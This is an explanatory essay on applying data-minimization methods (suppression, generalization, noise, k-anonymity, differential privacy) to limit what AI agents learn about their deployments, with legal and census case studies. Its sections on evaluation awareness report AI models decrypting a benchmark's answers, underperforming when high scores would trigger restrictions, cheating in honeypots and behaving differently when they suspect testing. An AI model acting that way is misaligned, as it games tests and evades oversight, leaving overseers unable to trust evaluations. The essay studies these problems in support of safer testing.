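# Limiting what AI agents know about their deployments through data minimization

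## What agents learn about their deployments, and why limit it

An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps toward a goal, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Companies use agents to write software, search for information, fill in forms and answer customers. Deployment is the real use of a model, as opposed to its training or testing. As a deployed agent works, it picks up deployment information, meaning facts about its setting such as which organization it serves, the country and date, how much depends on the result, who checks it, and whether the job is real or a test.

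Developers can limit what an agent knows about its deployment by withholding details or making them less precise. These methods come from privacy engineering, where statisticians and engineers apply them to personal data before passing it on. Developers might want to use them on agents so that safety tests predict real behaviour, and businesses might want them used so that a model receives only the business information it needs for the job. But an agent that lacks facts may do the job badly, and a capable one may infer the missing facts from the rest.

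### One job and its channels

Suppose an engineer at a company that sells billing software asks an agent to fix a bug that dates some customers' invoices a day early. Before the request, the agent receives a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever set up the product. The prompt might include the company's name, today's date, the operating system and a rule that a senior engineer must approve every change. The agent learns from the rule alone that a human will look at its work.

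An agent receives tool definitions along with the system prompt. These short texts describe each tool the agent can call and the inputs the tool accepts. The agent can learn little about its setting from a tool for running automated tests, but it can infer from a tool that publishes code to live servers that a mistake could reach paying customers.

An agent usually learns the most about its deployment from the files it works with. A software project keeps a history of its changes, each with an author's name, an email address and a time. Configuration files list server addresses, and a bug report may quote the customer who complained. Many projects also include a context file, often named AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, in which developers describe the project for the agent. If the agent searches the web for an error message, the pages it opens carry dates. It can also look for details itself, using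 one short command to print the machine's clock and another to list recent changes. A typical agentic job can involve hundreds of tool calls, according to the OpenAI study *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), and any of the results may contain a stray detail. Some agents also have a stored memory, notes from earlier sessions that the software inserts into later ones, so a fact that an engineer mentioned last month may turn up in today's job.

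Employers have the least control over what a model already learned in training. A model trained on public code may recognize the billing library, and from it the company, even if nobody has named either. Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) tested a simple version of this inference in *Taken out of context*. They trained models further on descriptions of invented chatbots. In one description, a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German, and in another, a firm called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked how Latent AI's assistant would reply to a question about the weather, the models sometimes replied in German, although the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German. The effect appeared only when the training data held many paraphrases of each description, and it grew with model size.

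This was a toy experiment on models now long out of date, but it shows a limit of every method of withholding information. Even if someone removes information from the prompt, the tools and the files, the model keeps whatever it learned in training. Berglund and colleagues worried that a model could recognize a safety test because it had trained on papers and code describing the test.

### What the job requires

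For the invoice fault, the agent needs the code that computes dates, a description of the error, the programming language version and, because the fault involves dates, the affected customers' time zones. It does not need the company's name, the engineers' names, the identity of the customer who complained or the notes from unrelated sessions. What an agent needs depends on the task, so one that corrects spelling in the same project does not need the time zones.

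Some facts about a deployment can't be separated from the work itself. An agent repairing invoicing code has to read it, and the code shows that the firm bills customers, in which currencies and under which countries' tax rules. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's deployment environment partly by its access (the channels through which it can affect the world), its permissions (the actions it may take) and its criticality (the importance of the systems it touches). An agent has to know most of its access and permissions, since it cannot call a tool whose description it has never seen. There is more room to withhold criticality, although an engineer may well prefer an agent that knows the servers are live and takes care.

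The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes between clues in a model's environment and clues in its task that could lead it to suspect a test. The study comes from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models. To tell the two kinds of clue apart, the institute compared its tests with records of its own staff using Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic. Clues in the task may be unavoidable, according to the study, because many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes work that nobody yet gives to models. A model could therefore reasonably suspect a test however realistic its environment. Privacy methods can reduce the clues in the environment but can do little about those in the task.

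### Necessity as a legal test

Data minimization is the legal principle of handing over only what a job requires. Article 5(1)(c) of the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law, requires that personal data be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purposes of the processing. Nobody can judge whether a detail is necessary without knowing what it is for, so the principle presupposes a stated purpose, which the same article requires separately.

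"Necessary" can be interpreted loosely, but the EU's highest court interpreted it strictly in a 9 January 2025 ruling about train tickets. SNCF Connect, which sells French rail tickets online, required every customer to tick "Monsieur" or "Madame". The association Mousse complained to the CNIL, the French data protection authority. The CNIL found no breach, reasoning that addressing customers by title was accepted practice in business correspondence. Mousse then took the case to the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, which asked the EU court how to interpret the regulation.

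The Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), a press release, summarizes the answer as a requirement that data collected for the performance of a contract be "objectively indispensable" to it. The full judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Arrêt de la Cour (première chambre)* (2025), is stricter than that phrase suggests, because the company must be able to show that the main object of the contract would fail without the data and that there is no workable, less intrusive alternative. The judges accepted that a railway has to write to its passengers and may wish to do so politely, but a generic greeting is enough for that. They also observed, subject to the French court's checking, that a wrong title would not affect the journey.

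SNCF Connect's stronger argument was that it could need to know a customer's gender for night trains, which have carriages reserved for passengers of one gender, and for assisting disabled passengers. The judges replied that the company could ask only those passengers. In France, according to the Conseil d’État's *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory*, the court then annulled the CNIL's decision and held that the company could not require a title. ILGA-Europe's *French Court orders end to mandatory gender titles on train tickets* dates that ruling to 31 July.

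Much of this reasoning applies to the billing agent. The company's name in the system prompt may be useful, but the repair does not depend on it. Developers could check this by putting a false name in the prompt, running the job again and seeing whether the repair changes. They could also supply time zones only for jobs that involve dates. Anyone who wants to include a detail would have to justify it.

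Limiting what agents know about their deployments borrows the idea of data minimization from law, but it is not itself a legal duty. The GDPR protects personal data, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. That includes the engineers' names in the project history, but ordinarily not the company's name, the release schedule or the fact that a job is a test, so the GDPR's data minimization rule doesn't oblige anyone to keep those from an agent. The aim is also different, because the GDPR protects the person the data describe, whereas a limit on deployment information restricts the recipient.

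### Suppression, generalization and noise

Privacy engineers reduce what a piece of data reveals with three basic operations.

- **Suppression** removes a detail altogether. Williams and colleagues, for instance, used ChatGPT conversations from which software had stripped account identifiers. In work on text the usual word is redaction.
- **Generalization** replaces a detail with a broader one, so that "a billing firm in Lyon" becomes "a company in France". Researchers who work on text often call this abstraction.
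- **Noise** is random error. Someone could shift every time in a server log by a random number of minutes, so that no single entry gives the true time.

Any of these changes can reduce utility, which is how well the agent does its task afterwards. Removing the complaining customer's name doesn't affect the invoice repair. Generalizing the time zone to a continent could hide the cause of the fault. Random shifts in the log would be worse, because they could produce the same kind of wrong dates that the agent is trying to explain.

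### Reasons for telling agents less

Developers test a model before release to predict how it will behave afterwards. That prediction fails if the model can tell a test from real use and behaves differently in each. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, and deployment awareness is its recognition that it is in real use. According to the essay *deployment awareness matters more than evaluation awareness*, a model gains evaluation awareness from an observation that would almost never occur in real use, and deployment awareness from one that would almost never occur in a test. The essay describes deployment awareness as the more dangerous of the two. Data minimization mainly affects deployment awareness, because it can remove from real jobs the rich, specific details that a tester would struggle to fake.

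Conventional tests can be very easy for a model to tell apart from real use. Williams and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to label records of its own work as tests or as genuine use. It labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the records from each group of conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. In its reasoning, the model mostly cited crude features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. The researchers then built tests from real conversations by keeping the opening of each one and having the model write the next reply afresh. On all three of their measures of evaluation awareness, the rates for these tests were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates for real use. Testers can therefore make tests more like real use by borrowing material from it. Withholding deployment information would also narrow the gap, by making real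 use less distinctive.

Whether recognising a test changes an agent's behaviour is less settled. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real work, on long tasks where the agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, the opposite of what one would expect if models behaved better when they knew they were being tested. Telling the agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, with correct and false descriptions moving them in opposite directions. This suggests that whether the agent thinks it is in a test matters less than what it thinks its supervisors are looking for, which it may guess from many small details.

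A more recent experiment suggests the opposite. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a task designed to tempt an agent into cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line to the prompt stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The experiment took a couple of days and used one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, simply telling the newest models that they are in a benchmark now changes their behaviour, though it had little effect on their predecessors.

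Limiting what an agent knows also protects sensitive information, regardless of how models treat tests. An agent that never received a customer's name cannot paste it into a public bug report, and an outsider who tricks the agent into revealing what it holds learns less. Williams and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information and damaging changes among the harms an unreleased model could cause if developers let it act on live systems.

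The agent itself could misuse what it knows. Bengio and colleagues list situational awareness among the capabilities relevant to a loss of human control over AI. They define it as a system's ability to access and use information about itself, the processes that can modify it, or the context of its deployment. In some experiments they cite, models scored lower than usual on ability tests after researchers told them that high scores would trigger restrictions on their deployment. Without that information, the models would not have had this reason to underperform.

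A practical objection to limiting what agents know is that they work better when they know their surroundings. The size of this benefit is uncertain, even for information that developers write specifically for agents. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran two leading coding agents on 17 real programming tasks, 288 runs in all, and found that context files had no measurable effect on whether the code was correct. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (2026) reports that context files raised the cost of the work and the number of steps, while those written by developers brought a slight gain that was not statistically significant. Because a context file mostly describes a project that the agent can inspect anyway, these results do not show that an agent could manage without the underlying facts.

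### How much models notice in 2026

In 2023, Berglund and colleagues judged that models at the level of GPT-3, not yet trained as assistants, had at best a weak grasp of their own situation. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often, and that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes an example from the following month. BrowseComp tests whether models can find obscure information on the web, and in some runs Claude Opus 4.6 recognized which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

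Models from different companies and countries have this ability. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reported in June that Chinese models had gone within a few months from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined six models whose internals can be inspected, using a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. In all six, the probe could separate test prompts from deployment prompts, scoring above 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. These scores are well short of reliable recognition, but they show that the distinction is present inside the models.

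Anthropic has looked inside its own models for signs that recognizing a test affects their choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found these signs in 43% of the transcripts from automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of its newest models, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the choices shifted, or in which direction, so a reader cannot tell whether the tests made the model look safer than it is.

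Models do not reliably write down what they can tell about their surroundings. According to 2026 work by Deckenbach and colleagues, cited in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), knowledge about evaluations that a model acquired in training may make it behave more safely even when it writes nothing about being tested. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often the model mentions testing in safety tests and in real traffic. The rates were similar except in one test of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards), but the report cautions that a model's silence is no evidence that it is unaware. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. Anyone who removes details from an agent's surroundings therefore has to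 ask the agent directly or examine its internal activity to find out whether it can still tell where it is.

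## Hospital records generalized to hide patients

A determined reader can still work out whose hospital record they are reading after the names are removed. American health agencies have suppressed and generalized details since the 1990s to make this harder, and researchers have measured how well that works.

### The governor's record

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for state employees in Massachusetts, collected hospital data on about 135,000 employees and their relatives. The commission considered the data anonymous, gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry. Yet each record of a visit held nearly a hundred details, including the patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex.

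Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in computer science at MIT, looked for the hospital record of Massachusetts governor William Weld. Sweeney (2002) describes in *k-Anonymity* how she bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for twenty dollars. The list gave each voter's name and address, along with the ZIP code, birth date and sex that also appeared in the hospital records. Six people on the list shared Weld's birth date. Three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his ZIP code. She could therefore match him to a hospital record and read his diagnoses and medications.

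In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, Sweeney (2000) estimated from the 1990 census that ZIP code, birth date and sex were likely to single out 87% of Americans, or 216 million of 248 million people. These details can identify so many people because they have far more possible combinations than there are people in a given area. Cambridge, for example, had 54,805 voters but 365,000 possible combinations (two sexes, five ZIP codes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years). In *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, Golle (2006) repeated the national calculation and got lower figures, 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle could not explain the difference without details of how Sweeney had collected and analysed the data.

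The Cambridge case is weaker evidence than it first appears. Barth-Jones (2012), in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*, points out that the voter list covered only about 55% of the city's residents, so a man missing from the list could have shared Weld's birthday and ZIP code. Barth-Jones estimates a 62% chance that no such man existed. News coverage made the match secure. Weld had collapsed on stage at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests, the date of discharge and the diagnosis of influenza. Anyone who had read those reports could have picked out his record without the voter list.

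How much a record reveals therefore depends on what its reader already knows. An agent can draw on its training and on web searches, so a developer who checks only whether the files name the company makes the same mistake as the commission.

### Hiding each patient among others

A quasi-identifier is a detail, such as a birth date, that doesn't identify anyone on its own but can when combined with others. Sweeney proposed releasing a table only when every record shares its quasi-identifier values with at least k − 1 others, a property called k-anonymity. If k is 3, someone who knows a patient's birth date, sex and ZIP code will find at least three matching records and cannot tell from those details which one is the patient's.

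Generalization is the usual way to hide patients in hospital records, and it can be very effective when a table has few columns. Golle found that gender, ZIP code and full birth date single out 63.3% of Americans. Replacing the full birth date with the month and year cuts that share to 4.2%, and giving only the year cuts it to 0.2%.

Suppose a hospital wants to share these six invented records with k = 3.

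| Patient | Born | Sex | ZIP code | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 March 1962 | F | 02138 | Hepatitis |
| B | 2 September 1962 | F | 02139 | Hepatitis |
| C | 30 June 1967 | M | 02138 | Hepatitis |
| D | 9 January 1974 | M | 02141 | Asthma |
| E | 21 November 1974 | M | 02141 | Diabetes |
| F | 5 May 1978 | F | 02139 | Fracture |

The quasi-identifiers are birth date, sex and ZIP code, and at the start no two records match. The hospital then generalizes one column at a time.

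| Step | Groups of matching records | k | What an analyst can no longer do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Birth date becomes year | D and E; the rest alone | 1 | Calculate exact ages |
| 2. ZIP code becomes 021** | A and B; D and E; C and F alone | 1 | Compare neighbourhoods |
| 3. Year becomes decade | Unchanged | 1 | Separate a patient born in 1962 from one born in 1967 |
| 4. Sex disappears | A, B and C; D, E and F | 3 | Compare men with women |

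The smallest group determines k, so the first three steps don't raise k, even though the analyst loses a good deal of detail. The hospital could have stopped after the second step and deleted patients C and F. That would have kept everyone else's year of birth and sex, but it would have reached only k = 2 and discarded a third of the patients.

### When everyone in the group has the same diagnosis

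The finished table still reveals three diagnoses. All three patients born in the 1960s have hepatitis, so anyone who knows that a neighbour born in 1967 is in the table can tell that he has it, even without knowing which record is his.

*ℓ-Diversity*, by Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues, estimates how often everyone in a group would have the same diagnosis by chance. In its example, 60,000 records are divided into groups of five, and each record has one of three diagnoses, unrelated to the patient's other details. About one group in 81 would share a single diagnosis, which would expose some 740 people. The paper also describes a reader who uses general medical knowledge to rule diagnoses out. If a group contains only heart disease and viral infections, and the reader knows that heart disease is very rare among people like the patient, the reader can infer that the patient probably has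 a viral infection.

Their remedy, ℓ-diversity, requires each group to contain at least ℓ "well-represented" values of the sensitive detail. The invented hospital could get closer to this by restoring the patients' sex and merging the two decades of birth. The women's group would then contain two cases of hepatitis and a fracture, and the men's group would contain three different diagnoses. The analyst could again compare men with women but could no longer compare the two decades.

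A reader could still guess hepatitis for any of the women and be right two times in three. One version of ℓ-diversity excludes such lopsided groups by requiring each group's entropy to be at least log ℓ. Entropy is −Σ p log p, where p is each diagnosis's share of the group, and it is highest when all diagnoses are equally common. The women's group has an entropy of 0.64 (using natural logarithms), short of the 0.69 needed for ℓ = 2. The men's group has an entropy of 1.10, enough for ℓ = 3.

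Diversity also has limits. If 90% of a clinic's patients have heart problems, heart problems will dominate at least one group however the clinic groups its patients. Machanavajjhala and colleagues acknowledge that, for any fixed ℓ, a reader who can rule out enough diagnoses can work out a patient's diagnosis, although the reader needs to know more when ℓ is larger.

The same gap affects deployment information. If a developer generalizes an agent's surroundings until jobs from fifty companies look alike, the agent cannot tell which company it is working for. But if all those jobs are real and no test looks like them, the agent can still tell that it isn't being tested. To hide that too, the developer would have to include a reasonable share of tests in the group.

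### Two American rules

The main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), led to two rules that put these ideas into practice. One governs records after a hospital has removed patients' identities, and the other limits the use of records that still identify patients.

Under the Safe Harbor method, a hospital removes 18 kinds of identifier relating to the patient or the patient's relatives, employers or household. HHS's *Guidance Regarding Methods for De-identification of Protected Health Information* (2012), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, lists them:

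- names;
- places smaller than a state, except the first three digits of a ZIP code where more than 20,000 people share those digits;
- all parts of dates except the year, with ages over 89 merged into a single category;
- telephone numbers, fax numbers and email addresses;
- social security, medical record, health plan, account, and certificate or licence numbers;
- vehicle and device identifiers;
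- web addresses and internet addresses;
- biometric identifiers such as fingerprints, and full-face photographs;
- any other unique identifying number, characteristic or code.

The hospital must also have no actual knowledge that the remaining data could identify someone. Once it meets these conditions, HIPAA no longer restricts what it does with the data. Alternatively, the hospital can keep some of the listed details if a statistical expert determines that the risk of identifying someone is very small. HHS concedes that neither method eliminates the risk and that both lose information.

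Safe Harbor is easy to follow because hospitals don't have to calculate k, but without that calculation they don't learn how well hidden their patients are. According to *Twenty Years of the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act Safe Harbor*, the standard was loosely based on Census Bureau rules and a couple of simulation studies, and there is still no agreed threshold for acceptable risk. When HHS drafted the rule, it considered setting a maximum probability of identification, such as 0.01, but decided this was premature.

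A similar list for agents might cover company names, email addresses, server names and exact dates. Software could apply it easily, but would miss details that are revealing only in combination. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) gives an example from children's cancer care, where a named specialist hospital, a rare diagnosis and a treatment date can together identify a patient.

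### The minimum necessary

HIPAA's "minimum necessary" standard is closer to an AI agent's situation because it covers people who use identifiable records in their jobs. Under HHS's *Minimum Necessary Requirement*, hospitals must decide which staff need access, to what types of information, and under what conditions. Routine requests can follow a standard protocol, while unusual ones need individual review. A hospital that lets someone see an entire medical record has to justify this in its policies.

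Treatment is exempt from the minimum necessary standard, so a doctor caring for a patient may see everything. The National Committee on Vital and Health Statistics, which advises the Department of Health and Human Services, recommended keeping the exemption in a 2016 letter, *Recommendation on the HIPAA Minimum Necessary Standard*. Witnesses had warned the committee that ending it could affect patients' care and safety, and even those who wanted to end it accepted that this would require technology hospitals did not have. An agent repairing a company's software is more like the treating doctor than a researcher who receives a table. The agent often cannot identify in advance which file contains the cause of the fault, and a wrong guess about what it needs could spoil the repair.

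For purposes other than treatment, many hospitals had done little to put the standard into practice. In its letter, the committee cites a survey by the American Health Information Management Association, a professional body, that 306 hospitals or health systems responded to. About half had policies on the minimum necessary and a process for checking requests against them. Fewer than a third had a working definition of the term or standard protocols for deciding what to disclose. When a contractor disclosed records for them, fewer than half knew what criteria it used.

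The survey asked managers about policies, so it does not show how much information individual employees looked at. Complaints give some indication, since the minimum necessary standard was among the five issues that federal investigators dealt with most often between 2003 and 2013. In their published cases, investigators blamed missing policies, poor training and careless handling of sensitive information.

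The difficulty is partly technical. NCVHS notes that paper files once limited access because they were kept in separate places, whereas electronic records are available wherever someone wants them. Automated reports from those records to public health departments have since raised new questions about the minimum necessary standard, according to Network for Public Health Law's *The HIPAA Minimum Necessary Rule in the Age of Data Modernization* (2025). A coding agent with a command line can just as easily reach everything in a project, and a written policy will not restrict it unless someone also restricts its permissions.

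HIPAA also lets a hospital rely on some requesters, such as public officials, to say how much information they need. Critics objected that nobody would catch officials who asked for too much. The same objection applies to letting an agent decide which files it needs.

### How often Safe Harbor fails

Estimates of the risk under Safe Harbor range from about one record in 8,000 to one in four, because researchers have tested very different data. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text* cites a review that found only six publicized attacks on health data. Just one targeted data that met an existing standard such as HIPAA's, and it identified 0.013% of the records. Sweeney estimated from the 1990 census that year of birth, sex and the first three digits of the ZIP code single out 0.04% of Americans.

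Both figures come from demographic details alone. In *Re-identification Risks in HIPAA Safe Harbor Data*, Sweeney, Yoo and colleagues tested data from a study of household pollution in California, using records that also described the homes. One team tried to identify participants, and another, which held the true names, checked the answers. The first team paid $35 for a tax register that listed each property's owner, age and number of rooms. In one neighbourhood, it correctly named 8 of 32 participants from data that met the Safe Harbor standard. When the second team replaced exact birth years with ranges of 10 or 20 years, the first team named only one.

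In *Risks to Patient Privacy*, Yoo, Thaler and colleagues instead collected local newspaper stories about people taken to hospital and looked for matching records. In Maine's data, 69 of 244 people matched exactly one record, and in Vermont's, 16 of 47 did. After the researchers reduced the data to the Safe Harbor standard, 8 people in Maine (3.2%) and 5 in Vermont (10.6%) still had a single match. A single match may occasionally be the wrong person, and these percentages apply to people whose accidents made the news, so they are weak evidence of the risk to the average patient. But they show that a reader with outside knowledge can narrow a patient down to one record even without the 18 identifiers. Much of the remaining risk comes from other details, such as diagnoses, and each Maine record had 99 fields.

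### Why generalization fails with many columns

Adding columns to a table divides people into exponentially smaller groups. *On k-Anonymity and the Curse of Dimensionality* (Aggarwal, 2005) considers a table of N people with d independent columns. If the generalized ranges in every column each cover a fraction f of the people, a combination of one range per column covers about N × fᵈ people.

Aggarwal takes f to be one half, so each column shows only whether a person is in the upper or lower half. This removes a great deal of detail, like recording age only as "over 40" or "under 40". In a population of 300 million, roughly that of the United States, ten such columns place each person in a group of about 293,000. The group shrinks to about 286 people with 20 columns and to about one with 28.

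For 2-anonymity, every combination that contains anyone must contain at least two people. Writing x for fᵈ, Aggarwal shows that the probability of this for any one occupied combination is

1 − Nx(1 − x)ᴺ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − x)ᴺ).

The fraction is the chance of exactly one person divided by the chance of at least one. With 300 million people, the formula gives an occupied combination a probability of passing that is above 99% for 25 columns, 46% for 28, 13% for 30 and less than 1% for 35. A whole table is much less likely to be safe, because every occupied combination must pass.

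Better grouping does not solve the problem, because as the number of columns grows, a record's nearest neighbour becomes almost as different from it as the most distant record. Merging even the two most similar records then destroys nearly everything that distinguished them, and Aggarwal proves that the loss becomes total as the number of columns approaches infinity.

The proof assumes that columns are independent, but real details tend to be correlated, which makes people easier to hide. Aggarwal therefore tested 10,000 artificial records that fell into clusters. Clustering helped, but once the data had more than 45 columns, almost no record had a match, even when every column was reduced to two ranges. In simulated shopping data, anonymity dropped sharply when a reader could know roughly 15 to 20 items. These were simulations, so the exact thresholds will differ elsewhere.

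Location records are a common example of data with many columns, since every hour adds another place. In 2013 de Montjoye and colleagues studied 15 months of mobile phone records from 1.5 million people and found that knowing where a person was at four different times was enough to single out 95% of them. Making the places and times less precise lowered that share only slowly.

Aggarwal suggested that adding noise might work better than generalization for such data. The US Census Bureau later added noise to the statistics from its 2020 count, under a mathematical limit on disclosure called differential privacy.

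### A working session as a wide record

A long agent session is a record with very many columns. The billing agent's first few files might show the programming language, the currency, the time zone and the engineers' working hours. Every later tool result can add another detail. If a million organizations used the same agent, twenty independent details, each true of half of them, would narrow the candidates to about one. Even heavily generalized tool results could reveal that many details over a long job.

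Many of these details overlap. Once an agent has seen prices in euros and comments in French, it learns little more from a Paris time zone. Barth-Jones's objection also applies, since no model has a complete register of deployments to match against, and a model that names a company may be wrong. But an agent doesn't need a register to recognize that a project is too detailed for a tester to have invented, and it sees more of that detail in a long session.

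Hospitals also have an advantage over developers because they can finish a table, count the groups and generalize further before anyone sees it. An agent's record grows as it works, and the agent reads each result immediately, so a developer would have to judge every new detail in combination with everything the agent has already seen. Sweeney's method also assumes that the data holder can recognize the quasi-identifiers. That assumption is reasonable for a column of birth dates, but quasi-identifiers are much harder to recognize in an error message or a code comment.

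Developers may do better to limit the number of columns than to generalize each one. They could divide a job into short sessions, each with only the files for one part of the work. This would keep the number of columns small as long as stored memory and project histories did not carry details between sessions. However, an agent that sees only one part may miss a fault in how the parts fit together.

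## Noise added to the 2020 US Census

Every ten years the US Census Bureau counts everyone in the country and publishes tables about areas as small as a census block, which may have only one resident. States use these tables to draw electoral districts, but federal law requires the Bureau to keep each person's answers confidential. For the 2020 count the Bureau added random noise to most of its figures because it had found that outsiders could undo the protections it used in 2010.

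### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

In 2010 the Census Bureau protected privacy mainly by swapping the locations of some households before it made its tables. It considered individual records much riskier than tables, so it released only a 10% sample of the records and identified locations only by areas of at least 100,000 people. Its tables covered every block, with no protection beyond the swapping.

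In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023), Abowd, Adams and colleagues tested whether the tables were safer. Most of them had worked for the Bureau, so they were also defending its decision to change methods. They took 34 of the 180 published sets of tables and tried to work out the block, sex, age, race and ethnicity of all 308,745,538 people counted.

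Reconstructing a person's record from census tables is easy for one block in Yankton, South Dakota. One table shows that the block has a single resident, who is White. Another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows no Hispanic residents. Combined, the tables give the man's complete record, which no single table contained.

For larger blocks, the researchers treated each published count as an equation and had software search for a set of records that satisfied all of them. A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents, 4 White and 12 Black. Separate tables gave the ages and sexes of each group, and only one set of 16 records fit them all. Anyone who knew that a 68-year-old man lived there could look up his race, because he was the block's only man aged 67 to 69.

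Critics doubted that this worked across the country. In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) disputed an earlier claim by Bureau researchers that they could re-identify 179 million people, or 58% of the population. He argued that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables, and that each would attach different names to the records.

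Abowd and colleagues had begun to investigate this possibility in 2019 by calculating how much any two reconstructions could differ. If ages over 21 are grouped into bands, only one reconstruction is possible for 70% of inhabited blocks, which are home to 97 million people. Nationwide, at most 20.1% of records could differ between two reconstructions. An outsider can repeat the calculation with published data to learn which blocks have only one possible reconstruction. Most of these blocks are small, and together they hold less than a third of the population.

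Other critics argued that the matches were no better than guesswork. In a block where nearly everyone is White, a guesser would get most people's race right without any reconstruction. Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at people whose race and ethnicity differed from the most common combination in their block, since guessing that combination is always wrong for them. There were 3.4 million such people in the blocks with only one possible reconstruction, and the method inferred their race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy. This is strong evidence against the guesswork objection, although 3.4 million is about 1% of the population and far below the earlier 58%. Neighbours often already know a person's race, but the researchers point out that the same approach could reveal more private facts, such as whether a couple is in a same-sex marriage or a child is adopted.

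The experiment also shows how much a little extra information can reveal. With 32 tables, the researchers could be certain of the records of 82.9 million people. Adding two tables about race increased that number by 14.3 million.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much a published result can depend on any one person's record. Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced it in 2006. They compared two databases that are identical except for one record, and required that every possible result be almost as likely with one as with the other:

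Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Here D and D′ are the two databases, M is the procedure that adds noise and publishes a result, and S is any set of possible results. e is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0, the results are equally likely with either database and so reveal nothing about the data. If ε is 0.1, one record can make a result at most 1.11 times as likely. The limit is 2.7 times when ε is 1 and 148 times when ε is 5.

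The limit set by differential privacy holds whatever the reader already knows, whereas k-anonymity protects only the details that someone has recognized as quasi-identifiers. But differential privacy still lets a reader learn about people in general. If a survey shows that smokers get more lung cancer, the reader can infer that a smoker who never took part is at higher risk.

For a simple count of people, a statistician can meet the limit by adding noise with an average size of 1/ε. The average error is one person when ε is 1 and ten people when ε is 0.1. An error of ten hardly matters in a city of 100,000, but it would make the count for the 16-person block in Alabama almost useless.

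Privacy losses add up over repeated releases. If the Bureau published the same count ten times, with fresh noise and an ε of 0.1 each time, the total ε would be 1, and a reader could average the ten figures to cancel out much of the noise. Losses also add up across different tables about the same people, so an agency has to set a total, called the privacy budget, and divide it among everything it publishes. If a budget of 1 is shared equally among 100 tables, each table has an ε of 0.01 and its counts are wrong by 100 people on average. Calculations on figures that already contain noise use none of the budget.

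### Noise in the 2020 count

The Bureau left each state's total population exact, as Michigan Public's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026) notes, because those totals determine how many seats a state has in Congress. It also kept exact the number of housing units in each block and the number of group quarters of each type, such as prisons and dormitories. It did add noise to the number of people living in each block, which swapping had left unchanged in 2010.

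The Bureau added noise to counts at every level from the nation down to the block. Software then adjusted the noisy counts so that none was negative or fractional and those for smaller areas added up to those for larger ones. This adjustment introduced its own errors. For example, if noise turned a count of 1 into −2, the software would have to raise it to at least 0. Such corrections tend to add people to small groups, and because the state's total is fixed, other groups must lose people.

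Researchers needed the figures from before the adjustment to separate the two sources of error. One user sued for those figures under the Freedom of Information Act. According to the American Redistricting Project, the Bureau announced in March 2023 that it would release them for the 2020 count, and the plaintiff dropped the case two weeks later.

In June 2021 the Bureau chose a total ε of 19.61 for the data that states use in redistricting, 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing. An ε of 17.14 allows a single record to make some result about 28 million times as likely, so the formal limit by itself guarantees very little. The Bureau also used a slightly weaker form of differential privacy, which allows a tiny probability of exceeding the limit. However, it divided the total ε among many tables and levels of geography, so only part of it applied to a block's figures.

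Because ε is so large, tests of actual attacks are better evidence of protection than the formula. Abowd and colleagues report that the 2020 system defeated reconstruction-based attacks. They also concluded that suppression and heavier swapping would either fail to protect people or damage the data too much for redistricting.

### Small places and electoral districts

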